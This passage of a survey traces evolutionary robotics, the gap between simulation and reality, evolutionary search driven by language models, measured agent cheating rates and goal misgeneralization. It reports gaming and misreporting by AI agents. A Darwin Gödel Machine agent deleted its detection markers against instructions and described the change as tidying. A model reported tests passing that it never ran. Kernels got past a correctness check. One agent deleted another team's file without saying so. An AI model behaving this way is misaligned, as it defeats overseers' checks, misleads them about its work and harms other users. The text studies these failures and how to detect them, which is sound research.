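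The run took about 12 hours and simulated more than three years of driving. With the lamps flashing, the resulting controller reached the triangle in 195 of 200 real trials. In one of the five failures, Jakobi was polishing the robot's rails and blocking the light. In two others, the robot was already on its way to the triangle when time ran out.

This was far better than the 80 per cent that the 1994 controllers had managed in good light, but the improvement was not all due to the simulator. Jakobi had first tried the 1994 type of network and genetic algorithm, and repeated runs failed to produce a reliable controller. The successful runs used a different network and a different way of encoding it. The failed runs also illustrate the method's main drawback, that random variation makes the task harder. With too much variation, no controller succeeds in simulation, so none can be transferred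 to a real robot.

### An eight-legged walker

In *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998), Jakobi evolved controllers for a robot about 30 cm long, with eight legs and two motors in each leg. A crude simulator seems poorly suited to a legged robot like this. When all sixteen motors move at once, legs can collide, drag the body along the ground or pull in opposite directions, and the results are almost impossible to predict.

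Jakobi observed that none of this happens when the robot walks properly, so the simulator had to be right only about good walking. It calculated the speed of each side of the body by multiplying the movement of each leg by how low the leg was, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adding the results. Suppose that two legs at 0.9 on this scale each push the body forward by 5 cm, while two raised legs at 0.3 each swing 5 cm the other way. The total is

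2 × 5 × 0.9 − 2 × 5 × 0.3 = 6 cm.

The formula is physically wrong, because a leg in the air can't slow a robot down. But a controller gets the highest total, 10 cm, when it presses the pushing legs all the way down and lifts the returning legs all the way up. That is how a real robot should walk, and for this gait the formula is roughly accurate. Jakobi also deducted points when the simulated robot was unbalanced or its belly touched the ground.

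Whether a simulator's errors raise or lower the scores of unwanted behavior can matter more to an evolutionary search than how large the errors are. Sims's first swimming simulator was fairly accurate for ordinary motion, but it gave extra speed to bodies that twitched. Jakobi's simulator was inaccurate for most kinds of motion, but its errors lowered the scores of controllers that did the wrong thing.

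The simulation of the sensors was even simpler. The controller had to walk forward when nothing was near, turn away from an object on either side, and back away from anything it bumped into. Jakobi tested these four cases in random order by setting the sensors to fixed values, with no simulated objects. This left so little for a controller to exploit that the walker, unlike the maze robot, needed no random variation in the simulator.

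Nearly every run produced a reliable controller within about 3,500 generations, which took 14 hours. Jakobi reports that the real robot walked, turned and backed away as intended, with the alternating gait that many insects use. The evidence for this is weaker than for the maze, because the robot had no sensors to record its leg positions and Jakobi gives no measurements of its walking. A bug in one early version of the program applied the penalty for poor balance at random, but the controllers evolved with that version also worked on the robot.

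Minimal simulations depend on the designer's understanding of the task, and Jakobi accepts that for many robots nobody can tell in advance which physical effects a successful behaviour will use. Using them also means giving up some of the original hope for evolutionary robotics, because the search can use only the effects that the designer has modelled. It could not find anything like Thompson's tone discriminator, which relied on properties of the chip that nobody had considered.

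### Testing a few controllers on the robot

Another way to deal with an unreliable simulator is to check it against the robot during the search. Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux developed such a method in *The Transferability Approach* (2013). They suspected that the controllers that score highest in simulation often transfer poorly to the robot, because they tend to exploit physics that the simulator models badly.

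Their search treats the score in simulation and the expected transfer to reality as separate objectives. It occasionally tests a controller on the real robot and measures how far the robot's behaviour departs from the simulation. It uses these tests to estimate the gap for untested controllers, assuming that controllers that behave alike in simulation will have similar gaps. If a new gait is equally similar to two tested gaits, with gaps of 5 cm and 45 cm, a simple average gives an estimate of 25 cm.

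A search that used only simulated scores would prefer a gait that covers 100 cm in simulation to one that covers 70 cm. But if the first gait is estimated to fall 60 cm short on the real robot and the second only 5 cm short, the second is better, with an expected distance of 65 cm rather than 40 cm. Koos and colleagues tried the method on a small wheeled robot and a four-legged robot with eight motors. In both cases, they found controllers that worked well on the real robot after only about ten physical tests.

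The method avoids behaviours that the simulator models inaccurately, but it doesn't correct the simulator. If the robot's best gait depends on a kind of sliding that the simulator models poorly, the search probably won't select it, even if the real robot would walk faster than the simulation predicts.

Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson had taken the opposite approach in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006). Their four-legged robot corrected its own simulator. It had eight motors, sensors for its joint angles and tilt, and no fixed description of how its parts fitted together. It worked in a cycle:

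1. The robot performed an action and recorded how its body tilted.
2. A computer evolved 15 candidate models of the body to explain all the recordings so far.
3. The computer looked for a new action on which the candidates disagreed most, and the robot performed that one next.

The third step makes each real action as informative as possible. If every model predicts a tilt of 10 degrees, performing the action can't show which model is right. If half of them predict 10 degrees and half predict 30, one action can rule out half of the models. After 16 actions, the computer used the best model as a simulator to search for a way of walking, and the robot tried the result.

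The researchers then removed part of one leg. The robot's movements no longer fitted its model, so the computer revised the model and found a new gait for the damaged body, without being told what had broken. The approach requires models that can represent the damage. A model that describes only the arrangement and length of the parts can represent a shorter leg but not a slippery foot. Because the gait still comes from a search in simulation, it can also exploit any errors that remain in the model.

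### Recovery from damage without a diagnosis

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Jean-Baptiste Mouret did not diagnose the damage. Before any damage occurred, the computer used MAP-Elites to build a collection of about 13,000 gaits for a simulated six-legged robot, including walking on its elbows. Each gait was defined by 36 numbers and stored with its speed in simulation.

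When the real robot breaks, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed and measures its actual speed. The computer then revises its predictions for the other gaits, with larger revisions for those that use the legs in a similar way. For example, if it predicted 0.30 m per second and the robot reached only 0.10, it lowers the prediction for a gait that is half correlated with the first by half of the 0.20 shortfall, perhaps from 0.29 to 0.19. The prediction for an almost unrelated gait hardly changes, perhaps from 0.27 to 0.26, and the robot tries that gait next. The full method also gives some preference to gaits whose speed is uncertain. The robot stops searching when it has found a gait whose measured speed is close to the highest speed still predicted for any other gait.

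The researchers damaged the robot in five ways, including removing a leg, and it typically found a working gait in less than two minutes. A robot arm used the same method to cope with 14 kinds of joint damage.

Cully and colleagues' simulator modelled an undamaged robot, so it was seriously wrong about the damaged robot that had to walk. Koos and colleagues needed gaits that worked on the real robot as they did in simulation, but Cully and colleagues needed only some gait in a varied set to still work. A large collection is therefore useful even if most of its gaits fail. The method can't help if every gait in the collection needs the broken part, and the robot must be able to survive several bad attempts.

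### Stronger optimization for robot swarms

Most of the experiments above test one method on one or two robots. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design of robot swarms* (2021), by Ken Hasselmann and colleagues, compares many methods on the same tasks. The researchers used several evolutionary algorithms, from simple to advanced, to produce neural networks for swarms of small wheeled robots. They then ran the networks on real robots without adjusting them.

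The neural networks did well in simulation but much worse in reality. The methods that optimized more strongly in simulation transferred worse, so the advanced algorithms had no advantage on the real robots. A method called Chocolate did better there. It assembles a controller from a short list of hand-written behaviours, such as moving towards a light, and conditions for switching between them, instead of evolving a neural network.

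A simple model helps explain why the gap between simulated and real performance grows as a search becomes more thorough. Suppose a controller's simulated score is its real quality plus an error, and both are normally distributed across controllers with the same variance. On average, error then accounts for half of the top-scoring controller's lead over the mean score, and that lead grows as the search tests more controllers.

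| Controllers tested | Simulated score of the best | Its real quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The figures are in standard deviations above the average controller. Testing a hundred times as many controllers widens the gap by half, although the model includes no deliberate exploitation. But the winner's real performance also improves, so a wider gap doesn't prove that the search has gone too far. Proof would require real performance to stop improving or get worse. This can happen when a few controllers benefit from very large errors, as Feldt's brake programs did when their forces became too large for the simulator to store.

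Chocolate's success, like Long and Rinard's results in program repair, goes against the early preference for small building blocks and few restrictions. The swarm comparison doesn't show whether Chocolate succeeded because its controllers have less freedom to adapt to errors in the simulator or because people wrote its modules with the real robot in mind.

### Domain randomization

Since about 2017, researchers who train robots by reinforcement learning have widely used domain randomization, a technique close to Jakobi's. For each trial, the simulator changes properties such as friction, mass, lighting or the delay before a motor responds. Josh Tobin and colleagues named the technique in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017). They reasoned that if the simulated scenes vary enough, the real world may look like one more variation.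 They trained a neural network to locate objects in simulated pictures with random colours, textures, lighting and camera positions. It could then locate real objects to within about 1.5 cm, although it had not been trained on any real photographs of them.

Jakobi slightly varied the features the controller should use and applied extreme variation to those it should ignore. Domain randomization usually starts from a full physics simulator and varies many of its settings within plausible ranges. The designer doesn't have to work out which features the behaviour needs, but the method gives less protection against a fault that is present whatever the settings. If a collision bug throws objects into the air at every level of friction, varying the friction won't stop a search from exploiting it.

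Someone still has to choose the ranges over which the simulation varies. If they are too narrow, the real robot may fall outside them, and if they are too wide, the controller may learn nothing or become very cautious. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, using a method that automatically widened the ranges whenever the simulated hand was doing well. A separate program chose the turns. The real hand solved the cube in 60 per cent of attempts when the solution took 15 turns and in 20 per cent when it took 26. Gradual widening directly addresses the problem Jakobi had with the gantry robot, where the first type of network could not learn the task with all its variation.

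### Legged machines in 2025 and 2026

In March 2026 a group at Northwestern University published work on robots whose bodies and controllers both came from a search in simulation. Sam Kriegman, who led the study, calls them the first robots to set foot outdoors after evolving inside a computer (Northwestern University, *These robots are born to run — and never die*, 2026). An earlier version of the research paper, *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025), gives the technical details.

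The robots consist of identical modules, each made of two rods joined by a sphere that holds a motor, a battery and a circuit board. Any module can roll and jump by itself. It has 18 places where another can attach, so two modules can form 435 different bodies. Yu and colleagues estimate the number of bodies with N modules as

864^(N−1) / N,

or more than 100 billion for five modules.

They trained a neural network to describe any body of two to five modules with eight numbers, then searched over values of those numbers for good designs. For each candidate body, they trained a new controller from scratch by reinforcement learning. The body's score was the average reward the controller received late in training.

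Northwestern University describes the search as mutation and breeding in which the best designs survive, but the 2025 paper describes Bayesian optimization, which estimates how good each untested design is likely to be and tries the most promising ones. Cully's damaged robot used the same method to choose its next gait. Bayesian optimization is not strictly evolution by variation and selection, but it raises the same question about transfer, because an automatic search picked the bodies for their scores in a simulator.

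Several features of the training made simulator exploits less profitable. The main reward for walking was

exp(−(0.6 − v)² / 0.15),

where v is the forward speed in metres per second. It is 1 at the target speed of 0.6 and falls to 0.09 for a robot that stands still. It also falls to 0.09 at 1.2 m per second, so an error in the physics that threw a robot across the floor would lower its reward. Sims's twitching swimmers gained from every increase in speed, however unrealistic. Yu and colleagues also deducted points for violent joint movements and ended a trial when the robot fell over.

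The simulation also used domain randomization, with the mass, friction, rod length and motor properties changing from one trial to the next. The real modules received their commands over WiFi, which caused unpredictable delays, so at each step the simulated robot carried out either its latest command or the one before, with equal probability.

Yu and colleagues built three of the designs, with three, four and five modules. The controllers were trained only on a flat simulated floor, but the robots walked over brick, grass, gravel, sand, mud and tree roots without further training. The three-module robot, which moves rather like a seal, had more trouble on loose gravel and slippery leaves. It dug into the gravel with its tail before it picked up speed, and it sometimes flipped over on the leaves and had to right itself. A single module could roll on concrete but not on grass.

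Earlier robots with automatically designed bodies repeated fixed movements indoors. Yu and colleagues say that designs that crawled or slid in simulation would work in reality only if the surface was exactly right. The new robots sense their orientation and joint positions and adjust their movements as they go. The researchers credit randomization for the successful transfer, but they don't compare the robots with others trained without it, so it's hard to tell how much randomization contributed and how much sensing did.

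There is also limited evidence that the simulator could predict which body would be faster. The three robots ranked in the same order of speed on a real flat floor as in simulation, but with only three robots, this would happen by chance one time in six. The researchers also guided the runs that produced the three-module design by favouring tall, symmetrical bodies with paired legs. The other two designs came from runs without this preference.

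The researchers tested recovery from damage on a different robot, a five-module quadruped they had designed by hand. They trained one controller on simulated examples of successful walking with the body intact, with one or two legs missing, and with only a single module left. When they cut the real robot in places not included in training, it moved further with this controller than with its original one. The new controller received no information about which modules were still attached. It had learned in advance to adjust its commands to how the body responded, so the robot, unlike Cully's, did not try out a series of gaits after the damage. When undamaged, the robot walked about as fast with the new controller as with the original.

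## Evolutionary search with language models and measured cheating rates

GenProg changed code at random. Current systems keep the evolutionary loop but have a large language model write the variations. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this idea to Evolution through Large Models, a method in which Joel Lehman and colleagues used a model trained on code to mutate programs. Lehman also led the 2018 collection of anecdotes.

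### The loop in AlphaEvolve

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. For each one, the user writes an evaluator, which runs a candidate program and returns a score. The evaluator serves as the fitness function, and the search works as follows:

1. The user supplies a few simple starting programs and some advice about the problem.
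2. The system picks some of the better-scoring programs and shows them to the language model.
3. The model writes changed versions.
4. The evaluator scores the new programs, the best of them join the population, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

In most of the study, the evolved programs searched for the answer rather than containing it. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best mathematical object found so far, and its score was the quality of the best object it found. One request to the language model could therefore start a search through millions of objects. If 1,000 programs each try a million objects, there are a billion chances to hit on one that scores well only because of an error in the scoring rule.

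### Checks that a wrong answer can pass

AlphaEvolve matched the best known solutions to most of the problems and improved on several. Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited faults in the set-up. Some evaluators used cheap language models that gave unreliable answers, and others checked a condition at only a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere.

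For example, suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it every 0.1, starting at 0. The function cos(20πx) equals 1 at every checked point but falls to −1 halfway between them. Halving the spacing would expose this function but not cos(40πx). Similarly, if the simulation had used a shorter time step, Sims's swimmers could have twitched faster.

A stricter evaluator also takes into account how quickly the function can change. If its slope never exceeds L and the points are h apart, everywhere is within h/2 of a checked point. The function can't be negative anywhere if every checked value is at least

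L × h / 2.

The slope of cos(20πx) reaches about 63, so with h = 0.1 it would need a value of at least 3.1 at every point, and it fails.

Georgiev and colleagues took similar precautions in some of their evaluators. In one problem, AlphaEvolve searched for the largest three-dimensional "sofa" that could pass through a corridor with two turns. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of steps, so the researchers counted only the small cells that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This gave a volume of at least 1.81, although they estimate the true figure at 1.84. In another problem, about points in a plane, a candidate scored minus infinity if two points were too close together. A rule of this kind would have excluded the physicists' solution in which all the carbon atoms ended up on one point.

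A separate final check is another safeguard. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search for a smaller proven upper bound on ω, where multiplying two n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω steps. Each candidate program ran for about five hours in ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds its results. A separate program then recomputed the best solution with exact fractions and rounded every logarithm in the direction that could not improve the bound. A candidate might still gain from a rounding error during the search, but the final check kept such errors out of the published result.

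The inputs an evaluator supplies can also create a loophole. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, a 2026 AlphaEvolve study, concerns singularities, points where a geometric shape is not smooth. Mathematicians simplify them by repeating an operation called a blow-up, and a rank that falls at every step can help prove that the process ends. In the first few runs, the evolved formulas used the number of exceptional divisors created so far. Each blow-up creates one, so this number counts the steps. A rank of 1,000 minus this count falls at every step of any test shorter than 1,000 steps, but it doesn't measure anything about the singularity. Removing the count from the inputs closes the loophole, much as shuffling the food did in Ellefsen's learning experiment.

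### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which converts ordinary machine-learning code into kernels and then evolves faster versions. Kernels are small programs that run on graphics chips. Sakana AI claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, but outsiders who tested the kernels could not reproduce these gains, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The company then acknowledged that its system had sometimes avoided the check for correct output by exploiting how the evaluation program used memory. Its statement, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) reproduces, credits readers with discovering this.

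Speed is a dangerous measure once the check for correctness has gone. The speed-up of a kernel is

time taken by the original / time taken by the new version.

If the original kernel takes 10 milliseconds, a real improvement to 5 milliseconds counts as 2 times faster, while a kernel that does no work and finishes in 0.1 milliseconds counts as 100 times faster. To prevent such exploits, an evaluator can run each kernel in separate memory, with no access to the correct answers, and check the output from outside.

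### An agent that removed the markers

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents, programs that use a language model to edit and run code. The language model stays fixed while the agents' code evolves. In each round, a parent agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The researchers test the resulting agent and add it to an archive if it can still edit code. Higher-scoring agents are more likely to become parents, but any agent in the archive can be chosen.

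After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. The best agent also solved 28.9 per cent of the tasks on another benchmark, Polyglot, while the original agent solved 14.2 per cent. Polyglot was not used to select the best agent, so most of the gain on SWE-bench probably did not come from a trick specific to that test.

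In a smaller experiment that went wrong, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that prevented the language model from making up tool calls. The model sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result instead of running the tool. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none. They had the agent's code insert special markers whenever it used a tool, then searched the model's own text for those markers as a sign that it was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points on each of three tasks.

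One agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector found nothing even though the imaginary tool calls continued. Another agent scored 1.67 by partly solving the real problem, for example by deleting imaginary tool calls from the text, but a search that kept only the top scorer would have discarded it in favor of the first.

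Zhang and colleagues could trace the fault because the archive preserved every change to the code. A comment described the change responsible as a switch to a structured format, so it looked like routine tidying. They report no later run with the markers protected, but they had already hidden the checking functions from the agents. They say such exploits were more frequent when the functions were visible, but give no counts.

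### What a language model adds to the search

As in the older cases, a long search is scored by a fixed evaluator, and any change that raises the score can spread, whether or not the experimenter would approve of it. The GenProg variant that deleted the answer files and the agent that stopped logging the markers both scored well by disabling part of the test.

Blind mutation could find such a change only by chance, but a language model with access to the evaluator's code can work out what would satisfy the evaluator. Random changes very seldom produce several rare features together, whereas a model that understands how the features fit together may write them all in one attempt. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from a language model, while its predecessor FunSearch, which used smaller models, needed millions.

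The same ability can make the intended solution easier to find. A language model can also follow instructions about what counts as cheating, which a random mutation can't. But an instruction doesn't change the score, and the agent that removed the markers had been explicitly told to leave them alone. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for programs that tile a square grid of any size with as few rectangles as possible, leaving one cell uncovered in every row and column. They tested the programs only on grids whose side length was a perfect square, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all of these, but one of its programs was optimal for only some of the other sizes.

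An exploit can also spread when the model is shown earlier candidates, because the model can copy even a rejected one. In ordinary evolution, a rejected candidate has no descendants and no further influence. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six language models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. Among those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated. Most agents still copied a cheat that was labelled as rejected, and 34 per cent cheated even after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down.

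Vaid's agents were collaborating and were not selected by an evolutionary algorithm, but the results suggest that a developer who finds an exploit in an evolutionary loop should both give it a low score and remove it from the examples the model sees. On a new problem with no earlier work visible, 70 per cent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those shown an empty record.

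Later systems let the search change more of itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine used fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes a 2026 successor, Hyperagents, in which the procedure that makes the modifications can itself be modified. The evaluator then needs protection from more possible changes.

### Rates with a denominator

These accounts come from the developers or from readers who tested their results, and they don't include the number of runs that contained an exploit. The older anecdotes lack this number too, but researchers now measure how often language-model agents cheat on fixed sets of tasks.

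In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

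| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and the rates of two models from the same company differ by a factor of almost eight. Cheating therefore depends heavily on the model, and at least some developers have found ways to make it rare on tasks like these.

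Small differences near the top mean much less. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its true rate could be almost as low as GPT-6.2 Sol's or almost as high as Gemini 4 Neon's. An average over 25 scenarios can also hide a concentrated problem. A model that cheats in 20 per cent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 has an average of

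20% / 25 = 0.8%.

A company whose work resembles that one scenario would see cheating in one run out of five.

Cheating that is rare in single runs can also become likely over a long search. If each new candidate has a 0.8 per cent chance of containing a cheat that the evaluator accepts, the chance that at least one appears in the 80 rounds of the Darwin Gödel Machine is about 47 per cent. With 1,000 candidates it is almost certain, and selection will favour the cheat if it scores well. These figures assume that the candidates are independent and that Gray Swan's rate carries over to a different task, and nobody has shown either. Even so, the calculation explains why a developer can't rely on a well-behaved model to make up for a weak evaluator.

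### What the rates depend on

Gray Swan counts more than score tampering as cheating. Faisal reports that in one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. This was careless or harmful, and an evaluator that measured only free space would be only part of the problem, because the agent had also crossed a boundary. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a run as cheating when a model goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Two organisations can therefore report different rates for the same behaviour.

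The measured rate also depends on how cheating is detected. UK AISI uses a language model to read each agent's reasoning and actions, and treats its results as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each successful case it reports, but also warns that it may have missed some. NIST also used old test records with different models and numbers of samples, which makes benchmarks harder to compare.

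If a model cheats in a share p of runs, and a detector catches a share s of those but wrongly flags a share f of honest runs, the measured rate is

p × s + (1 − p) × f.

If a detector flags 80 per cent of cheating runs (s) and 1 per cent of honest runs (f), a true cheating rate of 60 per cent appears as about 48 per cent, which still indicates a serious problem. A true rate of 1 per cent appears as 1.8 per cent, and more than half of the flagged runs are honest. False alarms therefore distort the lowest rates most.

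*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on a judge by planting loopholes in a benchmark of programming tasks and using a program to detect when they are exploited. It also tests whether a warning in the prompt also prevents exploits that the warning does not describe. The automatic count is reliable for the planted loopholes, but an agent might find others.

Another approach compares the score an agent can see with its performance on tasks the researchers hold back. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applies it to thousands of attempts at improving kernels and algorithms. As with the reality gap, a difference between the two can arise without cheating, because a search that keeps the best of many noisy scores will keep some that are high by chance.

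## Goal misgeneralization and what the evolved cases resemble

In goal misgeneralization, an agent's score is correct and the fault appears only when conditions change. This differs from an agent that disables part of its test, which gets a high score without doing the task. Several of the evolved robots and programs did well until conditions changed, but it isn't obvious whether their failures were goal misgeneralization.

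### Two definitions

Suppose a computer player gets points for reaching a coin. If it finds a bug that awards the coin from a distance, that is specification gaming. If it gets stuck at an unfamiliar obstacle, it has lost its ability. If somebody moves the coin and the player still dodges every obstacle but runs past the coin, that is goal misgeneralization.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations, and published the final version in 2022. Their definition has two parts. The system gets a low reward in the new conditions, and its movements look more like the pursuit of a goal than like a fixed set of responses. To judge the second part, they compare two probabilities for a recorded path:

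p(agent) = sum over possible goals of (prior for the goal) × (probability of the path given that goal)

p(device) = sum over possible devices of (prior for the device) × (probability of the path given that device)

A device here is a fixed table of responses, such as turning left at every wall. Behaviour counts as goal-directed if, on average, it is more likely to have come from an agent than from a device. The researchers tested this on artificial paths in a 20 by 20 grid. A path that led directly to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. A path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route had a probability of 0.07. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger worlds, so for video games the researchers proposed a likely goal and looked for behaviour that fitted it.

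In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the definition to any learning system. They also required that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it could do the task well after a little tuning. Otherwise they call the failure a loss of capability. They treat behaviour as consistent with a goal if it amounts to doing some task well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally or wants anything.

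Langosco and colleagues also distinguish goal misgeneralization from specification gaming by applying the original score to the unwanted behaviour. The score is high if the system is gaming its specification and low if it has misgeneralized. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same distinction but calls specification gaming "goal misspecification". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can have both problems if its designers choose an imperfect score and it also generalizes badly.

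### The coin that moved

In the platform game CoinRun, the player starts at the left and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin next to a wall at the right-hand end. When they then placed the coin at random locations the agents could reach, the agents still got to the end of the level competently but generally ignored the coin.

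An agent can collect a coin just because it lies on the agent's path, so the raw success rate is misleading. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper about the same game, reports that an agent trained in this way got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may mean only that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agents scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible.

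Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. When 2 per cent of levels (2,000 in 100,000) had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed the coin much less often. Shah and colleagues found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere.

The agent could have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested which by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. However, the critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. No single goal therefore fits the whole network, because the agent behaved as if its goal was to move right, while the critic's estimates matched the goal of reaching the wall.

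In another game, agents earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The agents trained with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

The length of a trial can cause the same problem. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a world where shields protected it from monsters. In 25-step trials, monsters were almost always present, so shields were nearly always worth having. When tested for 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters early, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in 100-step trials did not do this. Many of the evolutionary experiments also used short trials, such as the 24-second trials in the Khepera's corridor.

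Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, so the examples provide little evidence of how common it is. In one example they did not design, an agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training it sometimes had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that always went the wrong way, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could observe the penalties it was getting.

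### How often training must expose the difference

The 2 per cent figure from CoinRun might suggest that a little variety is always enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested smaller shares in three games about a mouse in a maze. In one, the mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. Suppose a share α of the training levels have the cheese somewhere else. A mouse that always runs to the corner scores 1 when the cheese is there and, at worst, 0 when it is not, so its average is at least

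1 − α.

If α is 1 per cent, the mouse loses at most 1 per cent of the available reward by ignoring the cheese, so training that stops within 1 per cent of the best possible score may produce a mouse that does this. With domain randomization, which here meant drawing levels at random from a fixed mixture, agents in two of the games misgeneralized until about 10 per cent of the levels exposed the difference, while in the third game 1 per cent was enough to prevent misgeneralization.

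Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried choosing the training levels by regret:

regret = best possible score on the level − the agent's score.

A mouse that always runs to the corner incurs no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. A program that looks for levels with high regret will therefore show the mouse more of the levels it fails. The researchers proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum can't misgeneralize on any level the program can choose.

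The results depended on how well the program estimated regret. When given the exact best score for each level, the most flexible version was robust even when only one level in 100,000 exposed the difference. With estimated best scores, it did worse than domain randomization in the game of keys and chests. The method also needs a correct reward on the rare levels and a way to find or create them.

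### Which goal a system learns

If two goals fit the training equally well, the score can't determine which one a system will follow. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this choice in 108 agents. They trained each agent to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained 96 of them to reach a second object. Next, they gave the agents mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24.

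The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, and modelled the probability that the agent would choose A over B as

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If object A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73 per cent of the time and A over C 88 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although their training had never rewarded consistent choices between objects. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second.

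Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a similar maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The objects and training differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show how hard it is to guess which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young also developed a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, with good accuracy in their mazes.

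Some failures that researchers call goal misgeneralization don't meet the stricter definition. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent controlled by a decision tree that a person can read. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved, and the tree showed that the agent had not learned the general task. When the researchers moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck. The paper presents this as goal misgeneralization, but Shah and colleagues would class an agent that only gets stuck as having lost its capability.

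### The evolved cases one by one

The table applies the same questions to five evolved cases from earlier sections, and to the Avida organism that counted its steps.

| Case | Was the score correct? | Did ability survive the change? | Does a different goal explain the behaviour? | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's falling creatures | No, it rewarded falling | They never walked, even in the original test | No | Specification gaming |
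| Ellefsen's networks, with food in random order | Yes, for the fixed order | No, they could not recognise food | No, only a rule of eating every other item | A shortcut that stops working |
| Ofria's organisms, in the main population | No, the filter missed fast replication on other inputs | Yes | Yes, fast replication, but selection rewarded it | Gaming a test |
| Thompson's circuit, at a new temperature or position | Yes | Mostly | No | Partial loss of ability |
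| The ninety-degree turner, on a real Khepera | Mostly, but only in a noiseless simulator | No | No | Reality gap |
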